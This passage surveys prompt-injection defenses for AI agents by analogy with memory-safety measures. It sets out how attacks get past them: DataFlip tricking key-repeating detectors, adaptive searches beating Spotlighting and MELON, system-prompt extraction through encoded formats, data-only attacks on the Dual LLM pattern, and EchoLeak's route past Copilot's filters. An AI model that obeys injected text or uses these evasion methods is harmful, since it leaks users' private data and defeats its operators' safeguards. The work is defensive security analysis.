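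Failed attempts are also less of a problem for the attacker than they are in memory attacks. A wrong address crashes the program, which an administrator may notice, whereas a model that doesn't follow an injection usually completes the user's task. If each attempt had an independent 5.95% chance of success, 12 attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

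### A new separator for every request

The original software comes with 84 separator pairs, all listed in its public code. If the model reveals the pair it is using, that pair remains valid for later requests. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, May 2026) fixes this by generating a new pair for each request. The software hashes the time, a session identifier and a random number, then puts 24 characters of the hash into each separator. This gives 2⁹⁶ possible values, far more than address randomization offers.

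They tested the change against a fixed attack that disguises its words by replacing letters with digits and adds a claim of urgency. The table shows the success rate over 100 runs in each case.

| Model | One of 84 fixed pairs | New pair for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45% | 38% |

The improvement is statistically significant on Llama but not on DeepSeek. The success rate of a second attack, which tried to override the model's instructions by manipulating the context, fell from 9% to 0% on Llama.

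Dorzhiev and Liu credit the unpredictable separators for the 50-point improvement, but by the guessing formula, secrecy can account for less than one percentage point of it. With 2⁹⁶ possibilities, 1/*n* is practically zero, so the 38% success rate on Llama must be *p*. If *p* had been the same with the 84 fixed pairs, *P* would have been only 38.7%, even for an attacker who guessed from the list every time, so something else must have lowered *p*.

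The most likely cause is the separator's new design. Every new pair has rows of equals signs, the label "BEGIN" or "END", and a long string of random characters, whereas the old pairs varied in design. Earlier tests had shown that design affects *p*. The attack also relied on odd spelling and urgency, and its text was the same in every run, so it didn't depend on knowing the separator. Testing one fixed separator in the new design would help settle the question, but the experiment didn't include that test.

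Leaked separators did not explain the successful attacks either. Llama's replies contained no separators in any of the 400 runs with the two attacks, yet many of those attacks succeeded. In another test, the attacker asked Llama to repeat the separators, and it did so in all 30 runs with the new design, but none of those runs counted as a successful hijack.

Using a new separator for each prompt prevents attackers from reusing a leaked one. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) studied 46 sets of system instructions that seven models had refused to reveal when asked directly. When the researchers requested the same instructions in a structured format, such as a configuration file, they succeeded more than 70% of the time. A fixed separator named in those instructions would leak with them, and the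 attacker could use it in later attacks. A single-use separator would already be out of date, much like a leaked address after re-randomization.

### Adaptive attacks on Spotlighting

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting in their study of adaptive attacks. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that revised its attacks after each failure succeeded more than 95% of the time on most models. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting combined with Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. Static attacks on that model succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting.

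The table compares each model with and without Spotlighting. The last column gives the median number of attempts before the search first succeeded, leaving out cases where it never did.

| Model | Static attack | Adaptive search | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 28% | 100% → 99% | 13 → 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 28% | 100% → 99% | 14 → 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% → 1% | 96% → 99% | 37 → 37 |
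| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 0% | 75% → 47% | 58 → 73.5 |

Spotlighting substantially protected only GPT-5 Mini, and the researchers expected that a larger search would defeat it there too. On the other three models, it barely increased the attacker's work. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 56.7% to 39.2%.

The published examples of successful attacks present the attacker's task as a routine step that the assistant must complete before doing what the user asked, such as notifying a coordinator before sharing a list of participants. None of them tries to imitate or close a delimiter. The model can identify the injected text as part of the data and still treat it as relevant to the task. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the defense and without it.

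They describe the version they tested as using special delimiter tokens, which suggests delimiting, the mode that Hines and colleagues considered weakest. The result is therefore weaker evidence about marking and encoding. Those modes might be harder to attack because they change the attacker's words, but an attacker could search for wording that still works after the change.

### Attacks that do not need the secret

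Random separators are a real counterpart of address randomization against attacks that forge the end of the data. The attacker needs the separator to do this, but cannot know it because the software has not generated it yet. A wrong guess only adds a meaningless string to the data.

Most prompt injection doesn't need the separator, so the premise fails for prompt injection in general. An attacker who wants a C program to run a library function must supply that function's location, but one who adds a command to Bob's notes doesn't have to locate anything, because the assistant will read the notes anyway. The false address needs the separator even less, since the user has asked the assistant to take Bob's address from the notes.

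Some memory attacks also work without an address. If the isAdmin variable sits just above the buffer, an overflow can reach it wherever the stack is, because randomization moves the two together. Shacham and colleagues used the same weakness to find a pointer on the stack without knowing the stack's location. But these attacks can reach only what lies at a known distance, whereas an attacker can use an injected sentence to request anything the assistant can do.

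Random separators are still worth considering because they add so little delay. The original version of Polymorphic Prompt Assembling adds about 0.06 milliseconds to each request, while a filter based on a language model adds 100 to 500 milliseconds. Developers who use random separators should test several designs and wordings on their own model, since changing the explanation in the system text shifted the attack success rate by more than 70 percentage points. They should also check the effect on ordinary tasks, because in tests by Nguyen and colleagues, fixed delimiters lowered task completion by 3.6 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 18.3 points on Gemma 3 12B.

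## Stack canaries and hidden-key injection detectors

A stack canary relies on a secret, as address randomization does, but uses it to detect an attack that has already begun. Several tools for language models copy this idea by giving a model a random string, or a task the attacker doesn't know about, and treating a change in the model's behavior as a sign of attack.

### The value beside the return address

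Cowan and colleagues introduced the canary in 1998 with StackGuard, a modified C compiler that adds instructions to the beginning and end of each function. The instructions at the beginning put a random value, the canary, next to the return address. Those at the end compare the value on the stack with the original. If the two differ, the program stops instead of returning from the function.

In Aleph One's example, the canary would take up bytes 21 to 24, counting from the start of the buffer, and the return address would shift to bytes 25 to 28. The copy writes bytes in order, so it must overwrite the canary before it can reach the return address.

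The defense has three premises. The attacker must not know the canary, because otherwise the string could contain the right value in the right place. The attack must change the canary on the way to its target. The comparison must run in code that the attacker does not control, which is normally true because the overflow changes data on the stack, not the program's instructions.

Attackers have found ways around the first two premises. A second bug that exposes part of the program's memory can reveal the canary, which the attacker then writes back unchanged. Some bugs let an attacker write directly to a chosen address, skipping the canary. An overflow that changes only a variable between the buffer and the canary, as in the isAdmin example, doesn't reach the canary either.

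Guessing the whole canary at once is impractical, but an attacker can guess it one byte at a time on servers that handle each connection in a copy of the same process, because every copy has the same canary. The attacker first overwrites only the first byte. A wrong guess crashes the copy. If the connection keeps working, the guess was right, and the attacker moves on to the next byte. A four-byte canary has about 4.3 billion possible values, but this method finds it in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts.

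### Canary words in the system text

Rebuff and Vigil, two open-source tools for detecting prompt injection, use canaries to detect unauthorized reading rather than the unauthorized writing that a stack canary detects. They add a random string, the canary word, to the developer's system text and search each of the model's replies for it. If the string appears, the model has probably revealed its system text. This check would miss both attacks on Bob's report, since neither makes the assistant reveal that text.

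The default versions also did poorly at detecting prompt leaks, the task they were built for. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) collected 11,000 prompts of 11 types that had each made a small document assistant running GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal its system prompt. Vigil's canary check detected none of these leaks, and Rebuff's detected at most 1% of the leaks from any one type of prompt.

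The model had repeated its instructions but left out the canary word. Gakh and Bahsi think the model did not regard this random string as part of its instructions. They also suspect that the punctuation Vigil puts around the string made it look like a programmer's comment. Moving the string to the middle of the instructions barely helped. The check improved only when they added a line telling the model that the string was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for its instructions. Rebuff's check then detected 41% to 94% of the leaks, depending on the type.

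This shows that the second premise is much weaker for text. An overflow must write through the canary, but a model can copy the sentences on both sides of a canary word and omit the word. With the extra line, the alarm works only if the model follows one instruction while breaking another. An attacker can also ask for the system text in a form that a simple search would miss, such as with the words in reverse order.

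The experiment used an old model, and newer models might treat the canary word differently. They also leak less often. About 2% of the same prompts worked on GPT-4o, and 19% worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Asking a model to repeat a key

Known-answer detection resembles a stack canary more closely, because it tries to detect text that takes control of a model. Before the main model sees any untrusted data, the software sends the data to a second model, the detector, preceded by an instruction to repeat a random key, such as DGDSGNH, and ignore the text that follows. If the detector's reply contains the key, the software passes the data to the main model. Otherwise, it assumes that an instruction in the data diverted the detector, and it blocks the data.

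Using GPT-4 as the detector, Liu and colleagues found this the most effective of the five detection methods in their 2023 benchmark. It missed 0% to 12% of injections made with their strongest attack, depending on the user's task, and wrongly flagged at most 7% of clean data. It did much worse against some weaker attacks. When the user's task was correcting grammar, it missed 86% of injections that began with a fake answer, and most of those then hijacked the main model.

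These injections overrode a request to correct grammar but not a request to repeat a key. An ordinary stack overflow cannot change the return address and leave the canary intact, because a single copy overwrites both.

### A detector trained to be hijacked

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap by making the detector more vulnerable to prompt injection. If the detector follows every instruction it finds in the data, even a weak injection will stop it from repeating the key.

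The training alternates between two steps. In the first, an automated search looks for injected text that hijacks the main model while the detector still repeats the key. The second adjusts the detector so that it fails to repeat the key for those injections but still repeats it for clean data. The trained detector missed at most 7% of attacks and raised almost no false alarms. An untrained detector missed up to 21% of attacks that used automated optimization.

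The paper assumes a strong attacker who knows the wording of the detector's instruction and has full access to both models. The attacker lacks only the key, which the paper compares to a secret key in cryptography.

### DataFlip

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can get past this check without knowing the key. The attack, DataFlip, injects an instruction that tells the model to repeat the key if the prompt contains a request to repeat one, and otherwise to do the attacker's task.

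Both models receive the same text, but only the detector's prompt asks for a key. The detector repeats the key, so the software accepts the data. Without that request in its prompt, the main model does what the attacker wants.

A key of seven random letters has 26⁷ possible values, so a single guess has about a 1 in 8 billion chance of being right. In 500 tests, each with a different key, DataFlip made DataSentinel's detector repeat the key 94.8% of the time. A reply counted only if it also included an extra word that the injection had asked for, which excluded any cases where the detector repeated the key because it ignored the injection.

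The closest memory attack is one that discloses the canary, but DataFlip is much easier to carry out. The bytes of an overflow cannot look up a stack canary and copy it into place, so an attacker first has to get the value out of the program and then put it into a new string, which usually takes a second bug. In DataFlip, the key is in the same prompt as the injected instruction, which can make the model look up the key and copy it.

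### Why the two errors add up

Choudhary and colleagues divide the detector's misses into two kinds. Let ε₁ be the probability that the detector follows the software's request for the key even though the data contains an injection. Let ε₂ be the probability that it follows the injected instruction instead. A given reply comes from following one or the other, so the probabilities add:

miss rate = ε₁ + ε₂ × *I*

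Here *I* is 1 if following the injected instruction produces the key, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary injection asks for something unrelated to the key, so *I* is 0 and the miss rate is ε₁. DataFlip makes *I* 1, so the miss rate becomes ε₁ + ε₂. The detector then catches the attack only when it follows neither the detection instruction nor the injected one.

DataSentinel's training teaches the detector to follow injected instructions, which lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂. Suppose ε₁ falls from 20% to 1% and ε₂ rises from 70% to 95%. The miss rate for ordinary injections then falls from 20% to 1%, but the miss rate for DataFlip rises from 90% to 96%.

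The table compares DataSentinel's detector with Mistral 7B, the model it was trained from. The ranges cover seven kinds of task, such as detecting spam or summarizing text.

| Detector | False alarms on clean data | Standard attack missed | DataFlip missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B before training | 79% to 100% | 0.8% to 8.5% | 4.5% to 11.7% |
| DataSentinel | 0% to 1% | 0% | 46.5% to 98.7% |

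Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the training made the detector less robust. The results only partly support this. The untrained model caught DataFlip only because it seldom repeated the key for any input, which also made it reject most clean data. Training made the detector usable, and a usable detector has to be able to follow instructions. The experiment lacked a fairer comparison with a model that already followed instructions well but had not been trained to obey injections. The table does show that a detector can catch every standard attack and still miss almost every attack designed for it.

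For six of the seven injected tasks, DataSentinel detected about 1.5% to 13% of DataFlip attacks. It did better on summarization, the task used in its training, but still caught only 53.5%. The complete attack succeeds when the data passes the detector and the main model then does the attacker's task correctly. The highest success rate was 88%, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the main model and sentiment analysis as the injected task. With no detector, that rate would have been about 94%, so the defense made little difference.

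### Attempts to repair the key test

Training on examples of DataFlip would help against those examples, but an attacker can express the same condition in many other ways. The training would also have conflicting goals, because the detector would have to obey injected instructions in general to detect them, yet refuse the ones that ask for the key.

Keeping the wording of the detector's instruction secret may not help much either. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the attacker could write a condition based on how the two prompts differ, since one has a fixed answer and the other's answer depends on the data. They did not test this version. It would probably work less reliably on a weak model, but improve as models get better at following complicated instructions.

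In their study of adaptive attacks, Nasr and colleagues also broke DataSentinel, using an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. The user wanted a text classified either by sentiment or as spam or normal, and the attacker wanted the other classification. The attack got past the defense in every case, and the main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

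The published example presents spam classification as the main task and sentiment as one clue to consider, so the attacker's task looks like a version of the user's. It does not mention a key. The detector presumably repeated the key because it followed its own instruction, the error DataSentinel's training was supposed to remove. This attack is like a memory exploit that leaves the canary untouched, whereas DataFlip is like one that restores it.

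The DataSentinel paper had already acknowledged a related weakness. The detector does worse when the attacker wants the same task done with a different result, such as getting a spam message classified as normal, because misleading data may then be enough without an instruction. The false address in Bob's notes, for example, contains no instruction for the detector to follow, so the detector repeats the key and the software accepts the notes.

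### MELON's second run

*MELON* (2025) describes a defense that compares tool calls from two runs of an agent instead of asking for a key. The first run uses the user's request as normal. In the second, the software replaces the request with a task that normally requires no tools, such as summarizing, and supplies the tool results from the first run as a single block of text.

The software stores every tool call from the second run. If a call in the normal run is similar enough to a stored one, the software treats the call as caused by text in the tool results. Storing every call lets the software match calls that the two runs make at different steps.

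Suppose the attacker has added a command to Bob's notes telling the agent to email a confidential file. Both the normal run and the second run send that email, even though the second run's only task was to write a summary. The two calls match, so the software raises an alarm. With the false address, the second run has no reason to send anything, so no calls match and the report goes to the attacker. MELON would probably also raise false alarms when the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list, because the items on the list could prompt the same calls in both runs.

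The substitute task serves as the secret, because an attacker who knows about it can write an injection that has no effect during the second run. When Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search full knowledge of MELON's design, it soon found such an injection, which included an instruction to ignore the attacker's command when producing a summary. This attack succeeded 95% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B.

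Without any information about MELON, however, the search succeeded 76% of the time. By trial and error, it found injections that caused the harmful tool call in the normal run but not in the second one. Human attackers also found 69 successful injections. The same kind of search had succeeded every time against Llama 3.3 70B with no defense, so MELON stopped about a quarter of the attacks from an uninformed attacker. Knowing the secret raised the attacker's success rate by only 19 percentage points, whereas an attacker who has to overwrite a stack canary without knowing its value almost never succeeds.

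### The premise that fails

Known-answer detection fails the first premise, that the attacker cannot read the secret. The attacker never learns the key but doesn't need to, because the model that reads the injected instruction can also read the key. The second premise also fails, because an injection can hijack the main model while the detector still repeats the key.

The third premise holds only in part. Ordinary software that the attacker cannot change searches the reply for the key, but the reply comes from a model that has just read the attacker's text. StackGuard's check, by contrast, reads the canary directly from memory, without relying on anything the attacker can influence to report it.

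One of Rebuff's other checks has the same flaw. It asks a language model to rate how dangerous a text is, from 0 to 1. Gakh and Bahsi gave an attack extra lines that imitated the rating prompt's layout, so the model rated a harmless string instead and returned 0. This worked even with GPT-4o, because the flaw was in how the software built the prompt.

Canary words, known-answer detection and MELON are not real counterparts of stack canaries. Known-answer detection does avoid one weakness of stack canaries, which attackers can sometimes guess byte by byte. It can use a new key for every check, and a partly correct key gains the attacker nothing.

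### Rotating the question

If a fixed check is too easy to recognize, a defender could keep changing it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this in an exploratory experiment with 1,950 sessions on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software put a simple factual question into each session, such as what the capital of Japan is, and scored the answer. It chose the question with a secret cryptographic key so that an attacker could not predict it.

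The attacker could still recognize many of the questions by their form. Two simple rules that looked for short factual questions identified between 38% and 60% of them, depending on the rule and the model. An attacker could write such a rule into an injection so that the model behaves well whenever a test question appears. Rotation changes the secret but leaves it in the prompt, where DataFlip found the key.

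The experiment gives less evidence about whether such an attack would succeed. In one attack, the injected text made the model answer that it needed more context. The check accepted this answer in all 150 sessions on GPT-5.1 and in 80 of 100 on Gemini. But the scoring was very lenient. Any reply that was neither empty nor a refusal got 0.7 points, and only scores below 0.5 raised an alarm. As Leong points out, a threshold above 0.7 would have caught these replies, but he did not test one. The lenient scoring also makes the low number of false alarms, one in 400 clean sessions, less impressive, because a stricter check would have to count an honest but oddly worded answer as a failure.

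### Keeping the secret out of the prompt

Hiding the check from the injected text would defeat a test based on the model's answer, because the model has to read the key and the data together for its answer to depend on the data. If the software asked for the key in a separate prompt without the data, the injection could not copy the key, but it could not disrupt the answer either, so the check would always pass.

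A check can avoid this problem by measuring something other than the detector's answer. Choudhary and colleagues suggest examining which parts of the input the detector attends to while it replies. This method puts no secret in the prompt, so an injected instruction can't make the detector copy one. Gupta and Tembey tested an attention-based detector that works roughly this way, and on one model it very reliably ranked successful attacks above harmless text.

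This would restore the first premise but not the second. An overflow has to cross the canary because of where the canary sits in memory. Nothing comparable forces every successful injection to shift the model's attention in a way the detector catches, and an attacker can search for one that doesn't.

Leong's main experiments give some idea of how such a search might go, although they concern filters for harmful requests rather than prompt injection. In them, a second classifier reads the same text as the first, and the software raises an alarm if their scores disagree. The comparison takes place outside both models, so the input text has no access to it. When attackers optimized their text against only the first classifier, the second still flagged 37 of the 49 inputs that fooled the first. When they targeted two closely related classifiers together, with full access to both, they ended with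 low scores from both on 11 of 20 prompts.

Secrecy seems to help here, but the defender has to keep an entire model secret. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the second classifier got past it with 12 of the 49 inputs.

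## Privilege separation and agents with limited permissions

Non-executable memory, address randomization and stack canaries are meant to stop an attacker from taking control of a program. Privilege separation is designed on the assumption that the attacker will sometimes succeed, and it limits what the compromised part of the program can reach. This approach suits language models, since no training method so far makes them ignore every injected instruction.

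### A monitor and an unprivileged child

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over the internet. To check passwords and start sessions for different users, it needs superuser privileges, which allow a program to read and change anything on the machine. Originally, the privileged process also handled everything that strangers sent over the network, so a single overflow could give an attacker control of the whole machine.

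*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) divides the work between a monitor process, which keeps the superuser privileges, and a child process, which handles the network traffic. Before the child accepts any data, it switches to an otherwise unused account and limits its file system access to an empty directory where it cannot create files.

For anything that needs privileges, the child has to send the monitor a request from a short list. The list changes as the login proceeds:

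1. At first, the child can request only the numbers needed to set up encryption and a signature that proves the server's identity.
2. After that exchange, it can ask only whether a username is valid.
3. It can then submit the user's password or key for the monitor to check.
4. If the check succeeds, the monitor starts a new child with the privileges of that user.

If the child sends any other request, the monitor shuts down. The allowed requests also reveal very little. For example, the monitor signs data for the child but never gives it the private key.

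The operating system enforces the boundary by preventing the child from changing the monitor's memory and by checking the child's permissions whenever it tries to open a file. Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker can take complete control of the child. The defense therefore works whatever the child does, as long as the operating system is sound and the monitor handles malformed requests safely.

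### The bugs it contained

Provos and colleagues examined five serious bugs in OpenSSH and the libraries it uses, and concluded that privilege separation contained all of them. Three could have given superuser privileges to someone who had not logged in. One of these was in zlib, an outside compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code would not have found it. Some of the five were unknown when the researchers wrote the defense.

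Separating privileges in OpenSSH required changing only about 2% of the existing code and adding some 3,000 lines. About 68% of the code, including libraries, then ran without special privileges. The change barely slowed logins, which took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

A captured child process can still use up the machine's resources or connect to other computers on the network. After login, it also has all the privileges of the logged-in user. This matters less because the data then comes from that user, who can already read any file the child can.

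### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a similar division for language models. A planner model receives only trusted text and chooses which tools to call. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but cannot call tools, and Willison assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes data between components. It stores anything untrusted in named variables and gives the planner only the names.

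For Bob's report, the planner could write these steps:

1. Open the meeting notes and store them as $NOTES.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in $NOTES, and store it as $ADDRESS.
3. Have it find the title of the report he wanted, and store that as $TITLE.
4. Fetch the file called $TITLE and store it as $FILE.
5. Email $FILE to $ADDRESS.

In the command variant, the attacker's sentence reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. But the attacker can change the sentence so that the quarantined model returns the attacker's address in step 2 and the title of a confidential file in step 3. The controller then carries out the planner's steps with the attacker's values. The pattern blocks the extra email, but this data-only attack achieves the same result. In the false-address variant, the attack succeeds even if the quarantined model works correctly. Willison later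 acknowledged a flaw in the pattern and welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that also checks where each value is going.

The pattern's strength is its narrow interface. The controller may show the planner the quarantined model's output only if software can verify it, for example by checking that it belongs to a fixed set of categories. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a much wider interface. Their "Sanitizer" is a model with no tools that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result and passes the remaining text to the agent. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of static attacks on GPT-4o from 57.7% to zero, while completed tasks fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. But an attacker who hijacked the Sanitizer could use it to write directly to a model that has tools. Fully compromising the exposed part would therefore defeat this defense,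 whereas OpenSSH's design takes that possibility into account.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and the protection fails if one mistake lets untrusted text reach the planner. An attacker could also use the quarantined model's summaries, which appear on the user's screen, to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

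*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a check between it and its tools. A policy lists the permitted calls, such as sending a Slack message to Alice, and ordinary code blocks any call the policy doesn't allow. The check works the same way whether or not an attacker has hijacked the agent.

Writing a policy for every request is difficult. Progent uses a language model to write the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the model reads any untrusted text. As the agent works, the model proposes updates based on tool results, which an attacker may have written.

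Progent therefore checks each update. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, the software applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that *P′* allows and *P* does not. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. Even a completely hijacked policy model cannot add permissions without that approval.

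How this protects Bob's report depends on the first policy. Suppose it allows the assistant to read the notes but not to send email. After reading them, the policy model must propose a rule allowing email to Bob's address. In the command variant, it might also propose the attacker's address, and a careful user would refuse. In the false-address variant, the user sees a request to approve one recipient, as expected.

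The first policy might instead allow email to anyone, since the user asked for an email. The policy model would later narrow this to the address in the notes, and the software would apply the change without asking the user. If the notes contained the false address, the assistant would then be allowed to email only the attacker.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on GPT-4o, with little effect on completed tasks. The software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0%, which came from the policies the model wrote. The rate was 2.5% when the first policy was never changed, and 0% when a security-conscious person reviewed every expansion. Three adaptive attacks on the update step, one of them modeled on DataFlip, raised the rate only slightly.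 Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a particular hotel, because no rule about permissions can distinguish one legitimate booking from another.

### Policies written by a model

A model can also write a policy that is too loose. On a second benchmark, Progent let through 3.9% of attacks, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions that made them look relevant to the user's task. Handwritten rules reduced this to zero. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that a malicious tool result could lead the update step to relax them. The solver detects such a relaxation, but it still takes effect if the user approves it.

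*ToolFence* (2026) ties permissions to particular recipients, much as Hardy's capabilities tied them to particular files. In its example, the payment to Alice goes through. An injected payment to Mallory fails because the software never created a capability for paying her. This works well when the user names the recipient. For Bob's report, the software would have to create the capability from an address in the notes.

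### A separate model for each app

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) divides an assistant by app. Each app runs in its own operating system process, with its own copy of the language model and its own memory. Apps can communicate only through a central hub, using ordinary software that accepts requests in fixed formats. The user has to approve these exchanges but can approve some kinds permanently.

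The hub also makes its own plan from the user's request and adds a warning to the approval dialog if an app requests something outside that plan. Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached an approval dialog, and all of those dialogs carried a warning. The test had no human users, so it doesn't show how many people would have clicked "allow".

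With Bob's report, the command in the notes could hijack the notes app's model but not the apps that hold files and send email. To send the confidential file, the hijacked app would have to go through the hub. But this request already requires the notes, file and email apps to work together, so the warning might not appear. The user would then have to notice the wrong file or recipient when approving the email, and a false address would look even less suspicious.

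IsolateGPT is not designed to protect an app from text that the app reads. If one app handled notes, files and email, as many office assistants do, the boundaries between apps would not separate those functions from each other. Isolation also adds delay, though less than 30% for three-quarters of the requests tested.

### Dropping privileges before reading

David C of the NCSC recommends a simpler rule, which he credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from some party, the model's privileges should drop to that party's. OpenSSH's child process likewise gives up its privileges before it reads anything from the network.

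After reading the shared notes, Bob's assistant could do only what the least trusted editor of the notes could do. It could not open the user's files or send email in the user's name, so both the attacks and the task itself would fail. The rule is a design principle that software outside the model has to enforce.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less restrictive. It lists three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. An agent should have at most two of them in one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Sending Bob his report requires all three, so the agent would need supervision to do it in one session.

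| Property restricted | What happens to Bob's request |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads the notes only if everyone who can edit them is trusted. |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The assistant can read the notes and send email, but cannot open the report. |
| External communication | The assistant fetches the report, but emails it only to approved recipients or after the user checks the message. |

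Developers have to enforce the Rule of Two themselves, using sandboxes, lists of approved recipients or approval dialogs. Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. For instance, an agent can browse the web first and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal data.

### Limits in coding and browser agents

Commercial agents combine several of these restrictions. Wu and colleagues note that ChatGPT asks for consent before taking actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are coding agents, can run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks access to most files and network addresses. OpenAI's Atlas browser, released in October 2025, can run its agent logged out of the user's accounts.

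A sandbox most closely resembles OpenSSH's unprivileged child process, because the operating system enforces its limits whatever the model does. But it does not control what a permitted connection is used for. If Bob's assistant is allowed to contact the mail server, it can send any file it can read to any address.

*When Context Gets Root* tested coding agents under two permission settings. The attacker put text in a project's description file to get the agent to run malicious code from the same project. Most of these attacks failed because the agents removed the harmful code, refused to run it, or asked the user first. The attacks succeeded more often when the agent's own software moved the text into the part of the prompt reserved for the user. Under one setting, Claude Code ran the code every time this happened, so the attack succeeded in 31.7% of all attempts. A permission system that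 relies on the model to decide when to ask the user for approval cannot contain a hijacked model.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take there. In Bob's case, the mail server accepts the assistant's login, but the login doesn't show whether the user wanted this particular email.

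### A test with six agents

Permission limits can also apply to each agent in a team. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested this on six agents that analyze financial documents. One agent coordinates the others, which retrieve documents, run code, analyze data, check compliance and write the results. A gateway outside the models lets each agent use only the tools for its role.

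The researchers combined these limits with three other defenses: signatures on messages between agents, filters on everything entering or leaving an agent, and a monitor for unusual patterns of communication. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each.

| Route of the attack | Warnings in system text only | With tool limits | With all four defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
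| Tool results | 43% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinator | 28% | 16% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defenses together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the last column the same way as the first gives 3.2%, so one of the published figures may be wrong. The tool limits eliminated privilege escalation because the gateway blocks any tool outside an agent's role, even if an attacker fully controls the agent.

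Yet the tool limits alone would have reduced the overall rate only to about 26%, because a hijacked agent can still do harm within its role. For instance, the compliance agent's job is to approve requests, so an injection that makes it approve a bad one breaks no tool limit, and the coordinator passes the approval on.

Signatures reduced attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This result is harder to explain, because a signature proves only which agent sent a message, and a hijacked agent's messages still carry valid signatures. The tests used models from 2024 and a fixed set of attack texts, so an attacker who adapted to the defenses would probably do better.

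### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack got past each safeguard:

1. **Retrieval.** Copilot adds passages to its prompt if they seem relevant to the employee's question. The attacker's email had sections on many common office topics, each containing the same instructions, so an ordinary question was likely to retrieve one.
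2. **Injection filter.** Microsoft's classifier looked for text aimed at an AI system. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant, so the classifier let it through.
3. **Private data.** The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its prompt, which could include internal files and earlier messages.
4. **Link filter.** The model put this information in the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them.
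5. **List of approved sites.** The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically, but it could contact only approved sites. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any address it received, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The employee only had to ask Copilot a question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral (*EchoLeak*, 2025) call the attack the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, although the thefts took place only in the researchers' demonstrations. Willison (2025) grouped it with similar attacks already seen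 in a dozen products.

Copilot never exceeded its permissions. It could read only what the employee could read, and it had no tool for sending email. Displaying an answer leaked the data, and an inventory of the assistant's tools would probably not have included that as a way to communicate. Ravia compares the attack to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to open files for it, which is another example of the confused deputy.

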